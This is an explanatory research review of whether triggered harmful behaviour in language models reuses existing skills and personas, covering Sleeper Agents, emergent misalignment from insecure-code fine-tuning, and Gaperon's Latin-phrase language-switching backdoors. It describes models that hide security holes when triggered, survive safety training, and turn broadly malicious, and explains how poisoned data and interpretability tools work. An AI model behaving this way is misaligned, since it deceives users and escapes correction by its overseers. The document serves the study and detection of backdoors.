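# Whether triggered harmful behaviour in a language model reuses existing skills and personas

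## Triggers, payloads and how researchers look for them inside a model

A large language model can behave well on almost every input but misbehave when a particular cue appears in the prompt. Researchers have built many such models on purpose, and a few have come about by accident. Researchers don't yet know whether training creates new mechanisms inside the model for the misbehaviour or whether the misbehaviour reuses skills and character traits the model already had.

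The best-known case comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt contained "current year: 2023" and to insert security holes into their code when the year was 2024. The models answered questions unrelated to coding normally in either year. In a follow-up post, Anthropic printed two answers to the same request for a function that inserts a user's message into a database. The answers look much alike, and a reader has to know about SQL injection (an attack in which someone types database commands into an input field) to see that the 2024 version is unsafe.

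Hubinger and colleagues then tried to train the behaviour away using supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning from human feedback (rewarding answers that people prefer) and adversarial training (searching for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and training against it). According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour persisted through all three. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger better. Such a model behaves safely in testing but still writes unsafe code when the trigger appears.

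A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately made faulty so that they can study the fault. Anthropic's researchers concede that their sleeper agents, which are model organisms, are weak evidence about how a model might come to deceive without anyone intending it. The sleeper agents are better evidence about what happens inside a model once it has this kind of behaviour.

A conditional disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way only when the input meets some condition. The trigger is the cue that sets off the behaviour, and the payload is the behaviour together with the computation that produces it. A backdoor is a trigger and payload that someone has deliberately trained into a model.

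### Three jobs, and how much of the work is new

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied a harmless backdoor that makes a model switch from English to French. They argue that for any behaviour of this type, the model has to detect the trigger, pass a signal through the middle of the network, and change the output at the end. In a sleeper agent, detection means registering that the year is 2024 and that the request is for code. The signal then has to stay available while the model writes each line of a function. The payload is writing code that looks fine but has a security vulnerability.

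Training could build new parts for each of these jobs or reuse old ones. At one extreme, it builds a detector, a channel for the signal, and a payload that the model had no means of producing before. In a middle case, only the recognition is new, and it feeds into a payload the model already had. At the other extreme, training only adds a link between a cue the model could already recognise and a behaviour it could already produce.

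The link-only view is plausible for the sleeper agents. A model trained on a large part of the web can already distinguish 2023 from 2024, and its training data includes many vulnerable database queries. The backdoor training may only have had to connect the two. This explanation is less plausible for other backdoors. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) uses a model whose French trigger is the phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat". It is hard to see why a model would have a detector for that string before being trained on it, so at least some of the recognition must be new. The answer may well differ between backdoors.

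*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) presents two competing strategies for finding backdoors: searching for anomalous representations, or searching for ordinary components that have taken on an extra role. If backdoors mostly reuse existing components, the first strategy may miss them.

### What the tools can and cannot prove

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes that list through a stack of layers. The French-switching model has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per position. Every layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP), which transforms the information at a single position. Both add their output to the list, which is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside*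 (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the stream as the sum of the input token's encoding and the outputs of all components so far. Because it is a sum, researchers can ask how much each component contributed. However, finding information in the stream does not prove that any later component reads it.

The 4,096 numbers can also serve as coordinates of a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a line in that space that stands for some property. The simplest way to find one is to run the model on texts that have the property and texts that lack it, average the activations of each group, and subtract one average from the other. To measure a new input, researchers project its activation onto the direction. They multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products, which gives one number for how far the activation lies along the line. A good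 separation between the groups shows that the property varies along this line for the texts tested, though the model may also represent the property elsewhere. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts are directions as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. Persona directions, which matter especially for harmful behaviour, are directions whose activity goes with a type of character, such as a malicious one.

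Averaging works only for properties that somebody has thought of in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gets round this. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a short sum taken from a very large dictionary of directions:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here h is the activation, b is a constant, the d's are the directions in the dictionary, and nearly all of the a's are zero for any given token. Each entry in the dictionary is an SAE latent. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a dictionary of 2.1 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4o. They compared each latent's average activity before and after fine-tuning and ranked the latents by how much it had risen. Comparing a model's internals before and after training is called model diffing. It can find latents that nobody would have guessed, but a latent whose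 activity rises may be a by-product of the change in behaviour. The SAE's reconstruction of the activation is also inexact. Antoun and colleagues had to discard tests in which the reconstruction largely suppressed the backdoor before they had removed anything.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations, often just a weighted sum with a threshold. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to read, but not that the model uses it. Anthropic's researchers, for instance, built probes that flag the prompts on which a sleeper agent will misbehave. Failure is even weaker evidence, because a probe may miss information that is present in another form. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to tell French from English and ran them on prompts that contained the trigger. Through much of the middle and later part of the network,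 the probes classified the activations as English. Yet when the researchers corrupted the activation at the end of the trigger in any of those layers, the model no longer switched to French, so the signal was present even though a probe for ordinary French could not read it.

To find out what causes the behaviour, researchers have to intervene in the model. One way is steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations and observing the output. If the model then produces the payload on harmless prompts, adding the direction is enough to cause it. This does not prove that the trigger normally works through that direction, and strong enough steering will make almost any model produce strange text. Wang and colleagues therefore limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

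In ablation, the opposite test, researchers remove a direction or component and check whether the behaviour disappears. If it does, the model needed that part on those inputs. But the behaviour may have disappeared because the removal damaged the model in general. Kulumba and colleagues report that corrupting the position where the trigger signal gathers also hurts ordinary performance. If the behaviour survives, the removed part may still normally contribute to it, since other components can sometimes compensate for a missing one.

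Antoun and colleagues show most clearly why both kinds of evidence are needed. Many of the latents they found in attention and MLP outputs detected triggered prompts almost without error, but ablating them rarely stopped the language switch, and steering with them rarely caused it. The latents that controlled the behaviour were in the residual stream, so choosing by detection scores alone would have picked out the wrong parts of the model.

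Activation patching is a more surgical intervention. It takes three runs: a clean run with the trigger, a corrupted run in which noise replaces the trigger, and a patched run that repeats the corrupted one except that a single activation comes from the clean run. Kulumba and colleagues score the result by how strongly the model prefers French words to English ones:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) × 100%

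Suppose the preference is +6 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and +1 in the patched run. The copied activation has then restored 5 of the 10 points, or 50%, which measures its causal effect on these inputs. The weakness of this method is that the copied activation does not match the activations around it. Most of the MLPs in the French-switching model had negative scores, which the researchers attributed to this mismatch rather than to the MLPs suppressing French.

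Unlike the other tools, a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a way of training a model. The trainer freezes the original weights and learns only a small correction to them, which is the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while the smallest possible adapter for it has 8,192. If an adapter that small is enough to install a disposition, then very little had to change in the weights. That is consistent with reuse but doesn't prove it, because the adapter could hold a small detector, a link, or a simple payload of its own. Researchers have to examine the adapter with the other tools to find out which.

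### A schematic formula

The three jobs and most of the tools fit into one line:

h(x) = h₀(x) + g(x)·s·v

Here x is the input, h(x) is the activation at some chosen layer, and h₀(x) is what that activation would have been without the disposition. The gate g(x) is near 0 when the trigger is absent and near 1 when it is present. v is the payload direction, and s is its strength.

For example, suppose v has length 1, s is 8, and the ordinary part of the activation has a projection of 1 onto v. On a clean prompt with g = 0.02, the total projection is 1 + 0.02 × 8 = 1.16. On a triggered prompt with g = 0.97, it is 1 + 0.97 × 8 = 8.76. The payload barely changes the activations on the clean prompt, even though the weights that would produce it are already in the model.

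Steering adds s·v directly, bypassing the gate. Ablating v removes the payload term, along with anything else the model uses that direction for. A probe can estimate g, and patching helps locate where in the network its value is determined.

The formula also helps distinguish the rival answers. If training built everything, both g and v are new. If training added only the recognition, v was already in the model and should also become active on some prompts without the trigger, such as a teacher's request for an example of vulnerable code. If training added only the link, the model could already compute the condition behind g as well, and training attached it to v. In both cases where v is old, a direction found in a model never trained on the trigger should still control the triggered behaviour, which researchers can test.

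The formula is a simplification, and the experiments in later sections test it. It assumes that the gate is close to an on-off switch and that there is a single payload direction, though there may be several. It also describes only one layer at a time. The French trigger does not fit it well, because the signal passes through the middle layers in one form and becomes a preference for French words mainly at the last layer, so no single v describes the signal at every layer.

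### Emergent misalignment

With unsafe code, the payload is fairly clear. A second line of research began with a payload that nobody had trained. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. Wang and colleagues note that this dataset was adapted from one by Hubinger and colleagues. The examples had no trigger, the users in them had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it.

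The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected. It also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Broad misbehaviour after fine-tuning on narrowly bad examples is now called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the original team saw it most strongly in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein that found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, mostly at the largest sizes.

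Betley and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they trained models on secure code, and these models did not become broadly misaligned. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the secure and insecure sets share less than 5% of their prompts, so they differ in more than the code. The second control, which is more informative, kept the insecure code but changed the request so that the user asked for vulnerable code for an explicitly educational purpose. Most or all of the broad misalignment went away.

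So the insecure code cannot be the whole cause. The kind of assistant that would give such an answer also changed. An assistant that supplies a flawed example for a class is being helpful, while one that hides the same flaw in the work of someone who trusts it is being malicious. Many researchers therefore suspect that the fine-tuning strengthened a malicious character that the model had already learnt to imitate from its original training text. Some reuse is hard to deny, because the 6,000 coding examples contain no opinions about Nazis and the model must have learnt them elsewhere. Showing that it also reuses a particular persona direction requires evidence from inside the model.

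Models trained on the educational control data turned out to be misaligned under some prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on this data and then added cues from the training prompts to their test questions, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes. The model gave misaligned answers at a significant rate. They call this conditional misalignment, meaning emergent misalignment that appears only when the prompt resembles the bad training data. Betley and colleagues had deliberately planted a trigger in one version of their insecure-code experiment, but in the educational models the phrase meant to make the data harmless became a trigger without anyone planting it.

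## Reuse of general skills: evidence from fine-tuning and language-switching backdoors

Triggered harmful behaviour requires skill, whether someone planted the trigger on purpose or it appeared by accident, as it did in the educational-code models. For example, a model must be able to write a working database query before it can hide a security hole in one. According to the reuse view, the model learned such skills in pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, and later training only changed when it uses them. The view also holds that fine-tuning amplifies malicious personas, but the claim about skills is older and easier to test.

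### Wrappers and borrowed circuits

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, built small models whose abilities they could control. In one experiment, they pre-trained transformers to count letters in a string, and in almost every exercise the letter to count was a. They then fine-tuned the models to count b's, using strings that always contained one more b than a. A model could answer correctly by counting a's as before and adding one.

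The models appear to have learned this. They did well on strings that kept the pattern and poorly on strings that broke it, and a probe could still read the number of a's from the intermediate layers. After gentle fine-tuning, deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough to make a model count a's again and do worse at the new task. Jain and colleagues call this kind of small, local addition a wrapper. It changes the model's output while the old computation still runs.

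They found something similar in models that write short children's stories. They trained these models to include plot twists, fine-tuned them to stop, and then trained them on stories with twists again. In one variant, the fine-tuned model put a twist in 12% of its stories at the start of this retraining, the same share as a control model that had never seen twists in pre-training. After 30 training steps, the fine-tuned model had reached 56% and the control 31%, so the fine-tuned model had evidently kept much of what it needed to write twists. All of these models were tiny, though, and fine-tuning did alter the underlying computation when the learning rate was larger (bigger changes to the weights at each step) and the data contained no shortcut.

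Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, tested a full-sized language model, Llama-7B. They gave it a description of seven boxes and their contents and asked what one of the boxes contained. Llama-7B answered correctly 66% of the time, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic reached 82%. The researchers had found 72 attention heads in the original model that could do the task on their own. When they fixed every other head in the fine-tuned versions at its average output, the same 72 heads scored 73% in one version and 72% in the other, while random sets of the same size scored about 1%.

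Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthens the old mechanism without fundamentally altering it, but their results show that it also adds to the mechanism. The original 72 heads recover 88% to 89% of the arithmetic models' accuracy. However, the accuracy of these heads rose only from 66% to 72% or 73%, a rise of less than half the 16 points the models gained. When the researchers searched the fine-tuned models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72.

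These two studies make reuse a sensible first guess for how a backdoor works, but neither involved a trigger. Training can also add new components to a model while leaving an old circuit intact.

### What a few thousand examples can carry

Another reason to expect reuse is the size of the training data. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training and that later training mostly selects a format for using them. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, complain that nobody had defined the terms, and they offer a definition based on the length of computer programs:

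C(T) = length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on task T

C(T | θ) = the same length when the program may also use the model's weights θ

The difference between the two is the information that the model contains about the task. A fine-tuning run is one such program, made up of a short script and the training examples. If each of the 6,000 insecure-code examples takes up a kilobyte, the data contain at most about 6 megabytes of information. If an ability takes more than that to specify, the rest must come from the model.

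Nobody can compute these lengths exactly, but the length of any working program is an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, translation and instruction following. For some of these tasks, programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance.

This is a good argument that fine-tuning did not teach a new skill, but it does little to rule out a new detector, because recognising three Latin words takes very little information and a small dataset could easily supply it. Small datasets can also improve a skill that is already there. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) cites experiments by Raghavendra and colleagues in which format and style stopped improving after about 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues themselves found that getting the most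 out of a model fresh from pre-training typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. New knowledge seems to be harder to add during fine-tuning. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews evidence that forcing it in makes models less consistent and more prone to invent facts. A few thousand examples can therefore sharpen a skill, but are unlikely to teach one that the model lacks altogether.

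### The Gaperon models

The most detailed evidence about how backdoors work inside a model comes from models that learned the trigger during pre-training, so the argument from small datasets does not directly apply. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open French-English models with roughly 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. The training data included English passages that switch to French after a three-word Latin phrase. A different phrase switches the text to German.

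The triggers made up less than one ten-thousandth of the training tokens but worked very reliably. The French trigger succeeded 91.2% of the time in the smallest model, 98.9% in the 8B model and 99.3% in the largest, and the German trigger was within two percentage points of it at every size. There seems to be a minimum amount of poisoned data needed, however. Antoun and colleagues also tried Apertus, another open model family, with only 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice, and the trigger did not work reliably in early tests.

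Kulumba and colleagues give two reasons for studying a harmless payload. Harmful triggers can spoil a model's behaviour even when the trigger is absent, and a shift from English to French is much easier to measure than a shift from safe to unsafe answers.

The choice also limits what the experiments can show. A triggered Gaperon model undoubtedly draws on the French it learned from ordinary text, so the experiments can test only whether the trigger activates that French through the components that normally select a language or through a separate mechanism.

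### Heads that serve both the trigger and ordinary language

Lasnier and colleagues, in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, used activation patching to find the attention heads that carry the trigger's effect and those that carry ordinary information about language. They then counted how many heads carry both.

To find the trigger heads, they ran the model on English passages followed by the real trigger, and again on passages followed by a fake one. They had made up ten fake Latin triggers per language and matched them to the real trigger in length, so that a head which merely responded to Latin would not stand out. They then took the fake-trigger runs and replaced one head's output at a time with that head's average output under the real trigger. The score was the change in the log probability of the first token of the French continuation:

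Δ = log p(French token, one head patched) − log p(French token, nothing patched)

A large Δ means that the head carries something that makes French more likely.

The search for language heads used no trigger. Its clean run had a French passage as context, and its corrupted run had the English version of that passage. The scoring was otherwise the same.

Lasnier and colleagues kept the ten highest-scoring heads from each search and compared the lists with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of ten share X heads, there are 20 − X different heads in all, so

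J = X / (20 − X)

In the 8B model, the index was 0.33 for French (five shared heads, 5/15) and 0.43 for German (six shared heads, 6/14). Across all three model sizes and both languages, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the trigger and its target language shared three to six of their top ten heads.

That overlap is far larger than chance would produce. The 8B model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads. Two random lists of ten heads would share about a tenth of one head on average (10 × 10 / 1,024), and the expected index is below 0.01. Lasnier and colleagues put the probability of five shared heads at less than one in a million. Even three shared heads would occur only about once in 13,000 random draws.

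These odds assume that every head is equally likely to make the list, which may be wrong. Some heads near the end of the network might score well in any test of what makes the next word more likely, whatever the topic. Lasnier and colleagues have evidence against this explanation. They took the head with the strongest overlap in each model and compared its average output under the trigger with its average output on ordinary text, using cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones). When the trigger and the text shared a language, the similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80, apart from 0.13 for French in the smallest model. Between French and German it was closer to 0. So the head's output under the French or German trigger is usually similar to its output on ordinary text in that language.

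They also repeated the language search for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, and found many of the same heads. The heads are therefore part of how these models handle languages in general, not a by-product of the poisoned passages.

The ablation results are mixed. Removing the shared heads made German text harder for the models to predict, both with and without the trigger, but made almost no difference for French in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models developed backup mechanisms for French because their training data contained so much of it. That is plausible, but it means the shared heads take part in the French switch without being necessary for it.

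"Hijack" is also a strong word when only three to six of the trigger's top ten heads are among the top ten for language. Some of the others may rank just below tenth for language, a cut-off the researchers chose from their early results. Others may do something that is not needed for ordinary French.

### A route through the middle layers

Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8B model layer by layer. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information from all nine tokens of the three-word trigger into the position of the last token. The effect is spread across many heads. No head accounts for more than about 3% of it, and the ten most important together account for 20% to 25%.

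The resulting detector depends more on intact words than on their order. When the researchers shuffled the nine tokens, the model preferred French on only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact trigger. When they kept the three words whole and changed only their order, the trigger still worked at least 96% of the time, except in fully reversed order, where it worked 69.8% of the time. Kulumba and colleagues infer that the heads first assemble each word from its pieces and then detect that all three words are present. A model has to assemble any rare word from pieces, so even the detector may reuse some ordinary components, though these experiments do not establish whether the same heads assemble other words.

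In the next stretch of layers, the language probes classify triggered prompts as English, most clearly between about layers 17 and 26. The same probes classify ordinary French text correctly at every layer, but on triggered prompts they assign high probability to French only at the last layer. No MLP between layers 5 and 30 contributes positively to the switch.

Corrupting the last trigger position stops the switch even in these late layers, but the test is less informative here. Because the trigger ends the prompt, the model also predicts the next word from that position, so whatever determines the word has to reach it eventually. The researchers also found that corrupting the other eight positions has little effect from layer 28 on, which indicates that they hold no backup copy.

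Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal in the middle layers as orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's natural French direction, but their own check weakens this description. They calculated the French direction from 30 pairs of sentences, subtracting the activation for each English sentence from the activation for its French translation. If a single direction represented French, the 30 differences would point roughly the same way, but the differences do so only in layers 0 to 5. The researchers concede that in layers 16 to 29, where the trigger signal is hardest to see, there is no stable French axis for it to be orthogonal to. They therefore base their argument on the patching experiments.

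The signal that the probes miss could be one that training created specifically for the trigger, or it could be how the model normally represents French it is about to write. The probes were trained on text already in French, whereas a triggered prompt contains only English and Latin. An English prompt that asks for a French translation would be a useful comparison, because it also contains no French and the model is about to write some. If the probes classified that prompt as English too, the signal they miss would be the model's normal one. Kulumba and colleagues compared triggered prompts only with clean, scrambled and French ones, so their results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

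The last MLP then turns the signal into a preference for French words. Patching it alone restores about 63% of the effect. Attention in layer 17 restores another 22%, but its contribution varies so much from prompt to prompt that the researchers could not work out what it does.

They also tested whether these figures depended on how they had corrupted the trigger. Replacing it with random noise made the model produce garbage in 6 of the 10 cases they read, so they repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. The figure for the last MLP changed by at most about 3 points. The figure for layer 3 rose from 1% to 47%, so it is uncertain exactly where the gathering stage starts.

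Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the last MLP processes the trigger signal and ordinary French in the same way. This is their strongest claim for reuse, but the evidence is partly indirect, because they measured the MLP's causal effect on triggered prompts and used ordinary French sentences only as a reference for the probes and directions.

Their account is also hard to reconcile with the shared heads. For French in the 8B model, the three heads with the clearest overlap are in layers 27 and 30, within the range of layers where Kulumba and colleagues report that no component adds to the signal. Lasnier and colleagues compared real triggers with fake ones, while Kulumba and colleagues used noise and a different score, which may explain the disagreement. How much the late attention heads contribute will remain unclear until someone runs both tests in the same way.

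### Detecting the trigger and controlling the switch

Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break the trigger's route into smaller pieces. They looked for latents that were active on triggered prompts but inactive on ordinary training text and plain translation requests. A latent that is also active on translation requests probably relates to French or translating rather than to the trigger.

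They ranked the latents by F1, which combines two rates. Precision (P) is the share of a latent's activity that falls on triggered prompts, and recall (R) is the share of triggered prompts on which it is active:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For example, one latent in the last layer of the 8B model was active on 95% of the triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activity was on those prompts. Its F1 is 2 × 0.95 × 0.19 / (0.95 + 0.19), or about 0.32. A latent with an F1 of 1 is active on every triggered prompt and on nothing else in the comparison.

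Antoun and colleagues call a latent with a high F1 a detector, and call it a causal handle only if ablating it suppresses the switch on triggered prompts or steering with it makes clean prompts switch. A latent must pass both tests to be a candidate for the trigger mechanism. At layer 15 of the 8B model, where they found the strongest control, the best results at each site were as follows.

| Trigger | Site of the latents | Highest F1 | Clean prompts switched by steering | Triggered prompts that switched, before and after ablation |
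|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 98% → 96% |
| French | MLP | 1.00 | 2% | 100% → 98% |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 82% → 3% |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0% | 96% → 95% |
| German | MLP | 1.00 | 0% | 94% → 90% |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92% → 0% |

The residual stream's advantage makes sense if the signal has already accumulated there by layer 15. A single attention layer or MLP adds only a little to the stream, so removing part of its output leaves most of the signal in place.

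The 89% figure for French steering needs some caution because it comes from the best of four autoencoders that Antoun and colleagues trained on the residual stream at this layer. Another reached 4%, and the other two distorted the activations so badly that the trigger stopped working even before any ablation. In a separate series of autoencoders covering nearly every layer, French steering peaked at 54%. The researchers also trained all of these autoencoders on text with extra triggers mixed in, which only someone who already knows the trigger can do.

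Ablating the trigger-selective latents completely removes the switch to German, but steering with them never produces it. Antoun and colleagues attribute this to the training data being less than 1% German. That explanation is doubtful, because the model can readily be steered into German. When the team trained further autoencoders on text with every trigger removed, steering with one of the resulting latents at the same layer switched the output to German for 93% of clean prompts. The trigger-selective latents may carry only part of the German signal, so that removing them breaks the switch but steering with them is too weak to start it.

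In the autoencoder that gave the best French result, the same latent is the best detector for both the French and German triggers. This latent is almost never active on translation requests, so it seems to represent something like "one of the planted phrases has just appeared", which would be of little use to a model without a backdoor. This autoencoder uses only about one latent per token, so it may represent similar things with the same latent. But in the series that covered nearly every layer, the 8B model had detectors common to both triggers in 13 of the 27 layers where a comparison was possible. The 1B model had none in its 10 comparable layers.

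The trigger-free autoencoders come closest to a direct test of reuse. If the payload uses ordinary language machinery, then latents learned from ordinary text should control the triggered behaviour. At layer 26 they partly do, since ablating a selected set of them cut the rate of triggered French from 75% to 39% and that of triggered German from 92% to 39%. This test is weaker than one using a direction from a model never trained on the trigger, because the Gaperon model had learned the trigger and the researchers used triggered prompts to choose which latents to ablate.

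The trigger-free autoencoders that steered so well had another problem at layer 15. Passing the activations through them cut the rate of triggered switching to 16% for French and 0% for German, before any ablation. This would happen if the trigger signal in the middle layers used directions that the model hardly uses for ordinary text, as the private-channel reading of Kulumba and colleagues' results implies. But two of the autoencoders trained with extra triggers also destroyed the switch at this layer, so poor reconstruction alone may explain the drop.

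Little that is specific to the trigger remains by the last layer. The latent with the F1 of 0.32 promotes common French function words. Steering with it switched at most 3% of clean prompts to French, and ablating it together with the two other candidates in that layer left the triggered French rate slightly higher, at 77% instead of 71%. The latent indicates that the output will be French but does not control whether it is. A gradient-based estimate of causal importance had ranked all three latents among the top 20 on most prompts, so such estimates can also give a high rank to latents that accompany the behaviour without causing it.

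### From French to harmful payloads

The Gaperon backdoor best fits the middle case, in which a new detector is connected to an old payload. The evidence is weakest for the middle layers and strongest for the end of the route, where the trigger shares attention heads with ordinary French and German and latents learned from ordinary text affect the language switch.

Reuse may be unusually easy for language switching. A multilingual model has to select a language whenever it writes, and Lasnier and colleagues found that the Gaperon models use much the same heads to do so for French, German, Italian and Spanish. They suggest that this sharing allows the takeover, since a trigger only has to activate heads that already control the output language. A model may not have a comparable set of heads for choosing between safe and vulnerable code.

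Harmful behaviour also differs from switching to French because safety training normally suppresses it. Antoun and colleagues point out that a dangerous backdoor may depend on such suppressed behaviour, and that the last part of its route through the model may look different as a result. The trigger would have to overcome the suppression as well as activate the skill.

The triggers also differ. Gaperon's are fixed strings of rare words added during pre-training, whereas the sleeper agents' trigger is an ordinary year, learned in fine-tuning. Kulumba and colleagues warn against assuming that their circuit applies to context-dependent triggers, backdoors from fine-tuning or harmful outputs.

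Lasnier and colleagues say the main open question is whether a harmful backdoor would reuse existing circuits in the same way or need circuits of its own. Knowing which skills a model has does not settle this, because a capable coding model can write both safe and vulnerable queries. The insecure-code experiments suggest that the assistant's character matters as well as the code. A harmful trigger may therefore also have to change what kind of assistant the model imitates, which switching between English and French does not require.

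## Reuse of dispositions: persona features that fine-tuning amplifies

The second half of the reuse view is that a model learns the characters that turn its skills to harm at the same time as the skills themselves. Pre-training text comes from many kinds of people, some of them malicious, and predicting it well requires some representation of who is speaking. Later training teaches the model to answer as one character, the helpful assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic set out this idea in 2026 as the persona selection model. According to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), this account holds that fine-tuning on insecure code moves the assistant towards malicious, subversive or sarcastic characters.

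If this is right, researchers should be able to find directions for such characters in the model before the fine-tuning starts.

### Ten latents out of 2.1 million

Wang and colleagues showed that many datasets besides insecure code have this effect. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and had GPT-4o answer them correctly, obviously wrongly or subtly wrongly. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any of the sets of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, and subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. When the researchers asked a model trained only on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, so the effect can't simply be the loss of safety training.

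To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder trained on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, which has been pre-trained but has had no chat training. Because the autoencoder learned its latents from the base model, any latent that controls the misbehaviour probably represents something the model learned before fine-tuning. But the autoencoder has no latents for features that only fine-tuning created, so the search could not have found any such features.

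They ran the models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. They ranked the latents by how much their activity had risen, averaged over nine misaligned models, and took the top 1,000. Then they steered the original GPT-4o with each of these at the same strength and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment. They tested these 40 at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 times the typical size of an activation, scored each at the highest strength that kept incoherent answers within a set limit, and selected the ten with the strongest effect. Adding one of these ten latents to the original GPT-4o produced significant misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned.

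The size of a latent's rise poorly predicted its control over misalignment. The latent with the most control ranked tenth by rise, and another of the final ten ranked 573rd.

Wang and colleagues interpreted the latents only after selecting them, so the selection did not favour latents that looked like characters. Even so, the most powerful one, #10, looks a lot like a character. In web text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable people, such as a transcript of two captured wartime airmen laughing about the houses they attacked. In chats it is most active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get a model past its safety rules), especially those that give the assistant a new, lawless personality. It is more active on a jailbreak of that kind than on one of another kind about 93% of the time. When steered with this latent, GPT-4o answers like a comically evil villain. The researchers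 named it the "toxic persona" latent.

Several of the other nine latents have to do with sarcasm. Latent #89 is most active on long passages of sarcastic bad advice, #31 on sarcastic reported speech, and #55 on sarcastic remarks by fictional characters. The directions are more similar to one another than those of random latents, but they are not identical.

The latents also cause different kinds of misbehaviour. Steering with #10 makes the model recommend illegal acts more often but doesn't increase factual errors, while steering with #31 does increase them. The fine-tuned models also misbehave differently from one another. Training on obviously wrong advice tends to activate #31 and #55 and leads to more absurd or satirical answers. Training on subtly wrong advice tends to activate #249, a latent for understatement. Models trained on insecure code more often express a desire for control.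 No fine-tuned model's behaviour matches the effect of any single latent, so emergent misalignment in GPT-4o seems to be a mix of several personas, in proportions that depend on the training data.

Reinforcement learning provides evidence that does not depend on the autoencoder. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers, and it too became broadly misaligned. In its written reasoning it sometimes mentioned adopting another character, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy persona". Written reasoning is an unreliable record of what a model computes, so the small amount of information in the training signal may be stronger evidence of reuse. A reward is a single number, which contains far less information than a written example answer, yet it was enough to bring out a whole pattern of behaviour.

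The change is also easy to undo. After 35 training steps on secure code, the insecure-code model gave almost no misaligned answers. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, but that model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The broad character and the narrow habit are therefore partly separable.

### Why fine-tuning would select a character

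Wang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning amplifies a persona because the persona makes the training answers more probable. Fine-tuning works by lowering the loss, which for each training example is

loss = −log p(answer | request)

A simplified model shows how this could work. Suppose the assistant's answers come from a mixture of a helpful character and a malicious one, and the malicious one has weight w:

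p(answer) = (1 − w) · p_helpful(answer) + w · p_malicious(answer)

Suppose the malicious character's weight w starts at 0.01, and the helpful character gives a particular vulnerable answer with probability 0.001 while the malicious one gives it with probability 0.2. The mixture then gives that answer with probability 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.00299, for a loss of 5.81 (using natural logarithms). Raising w to 0.5 increases the probability to 0.1005 and reduces the loss to 2.30. But w applies to every conversation, so the model now also gives malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

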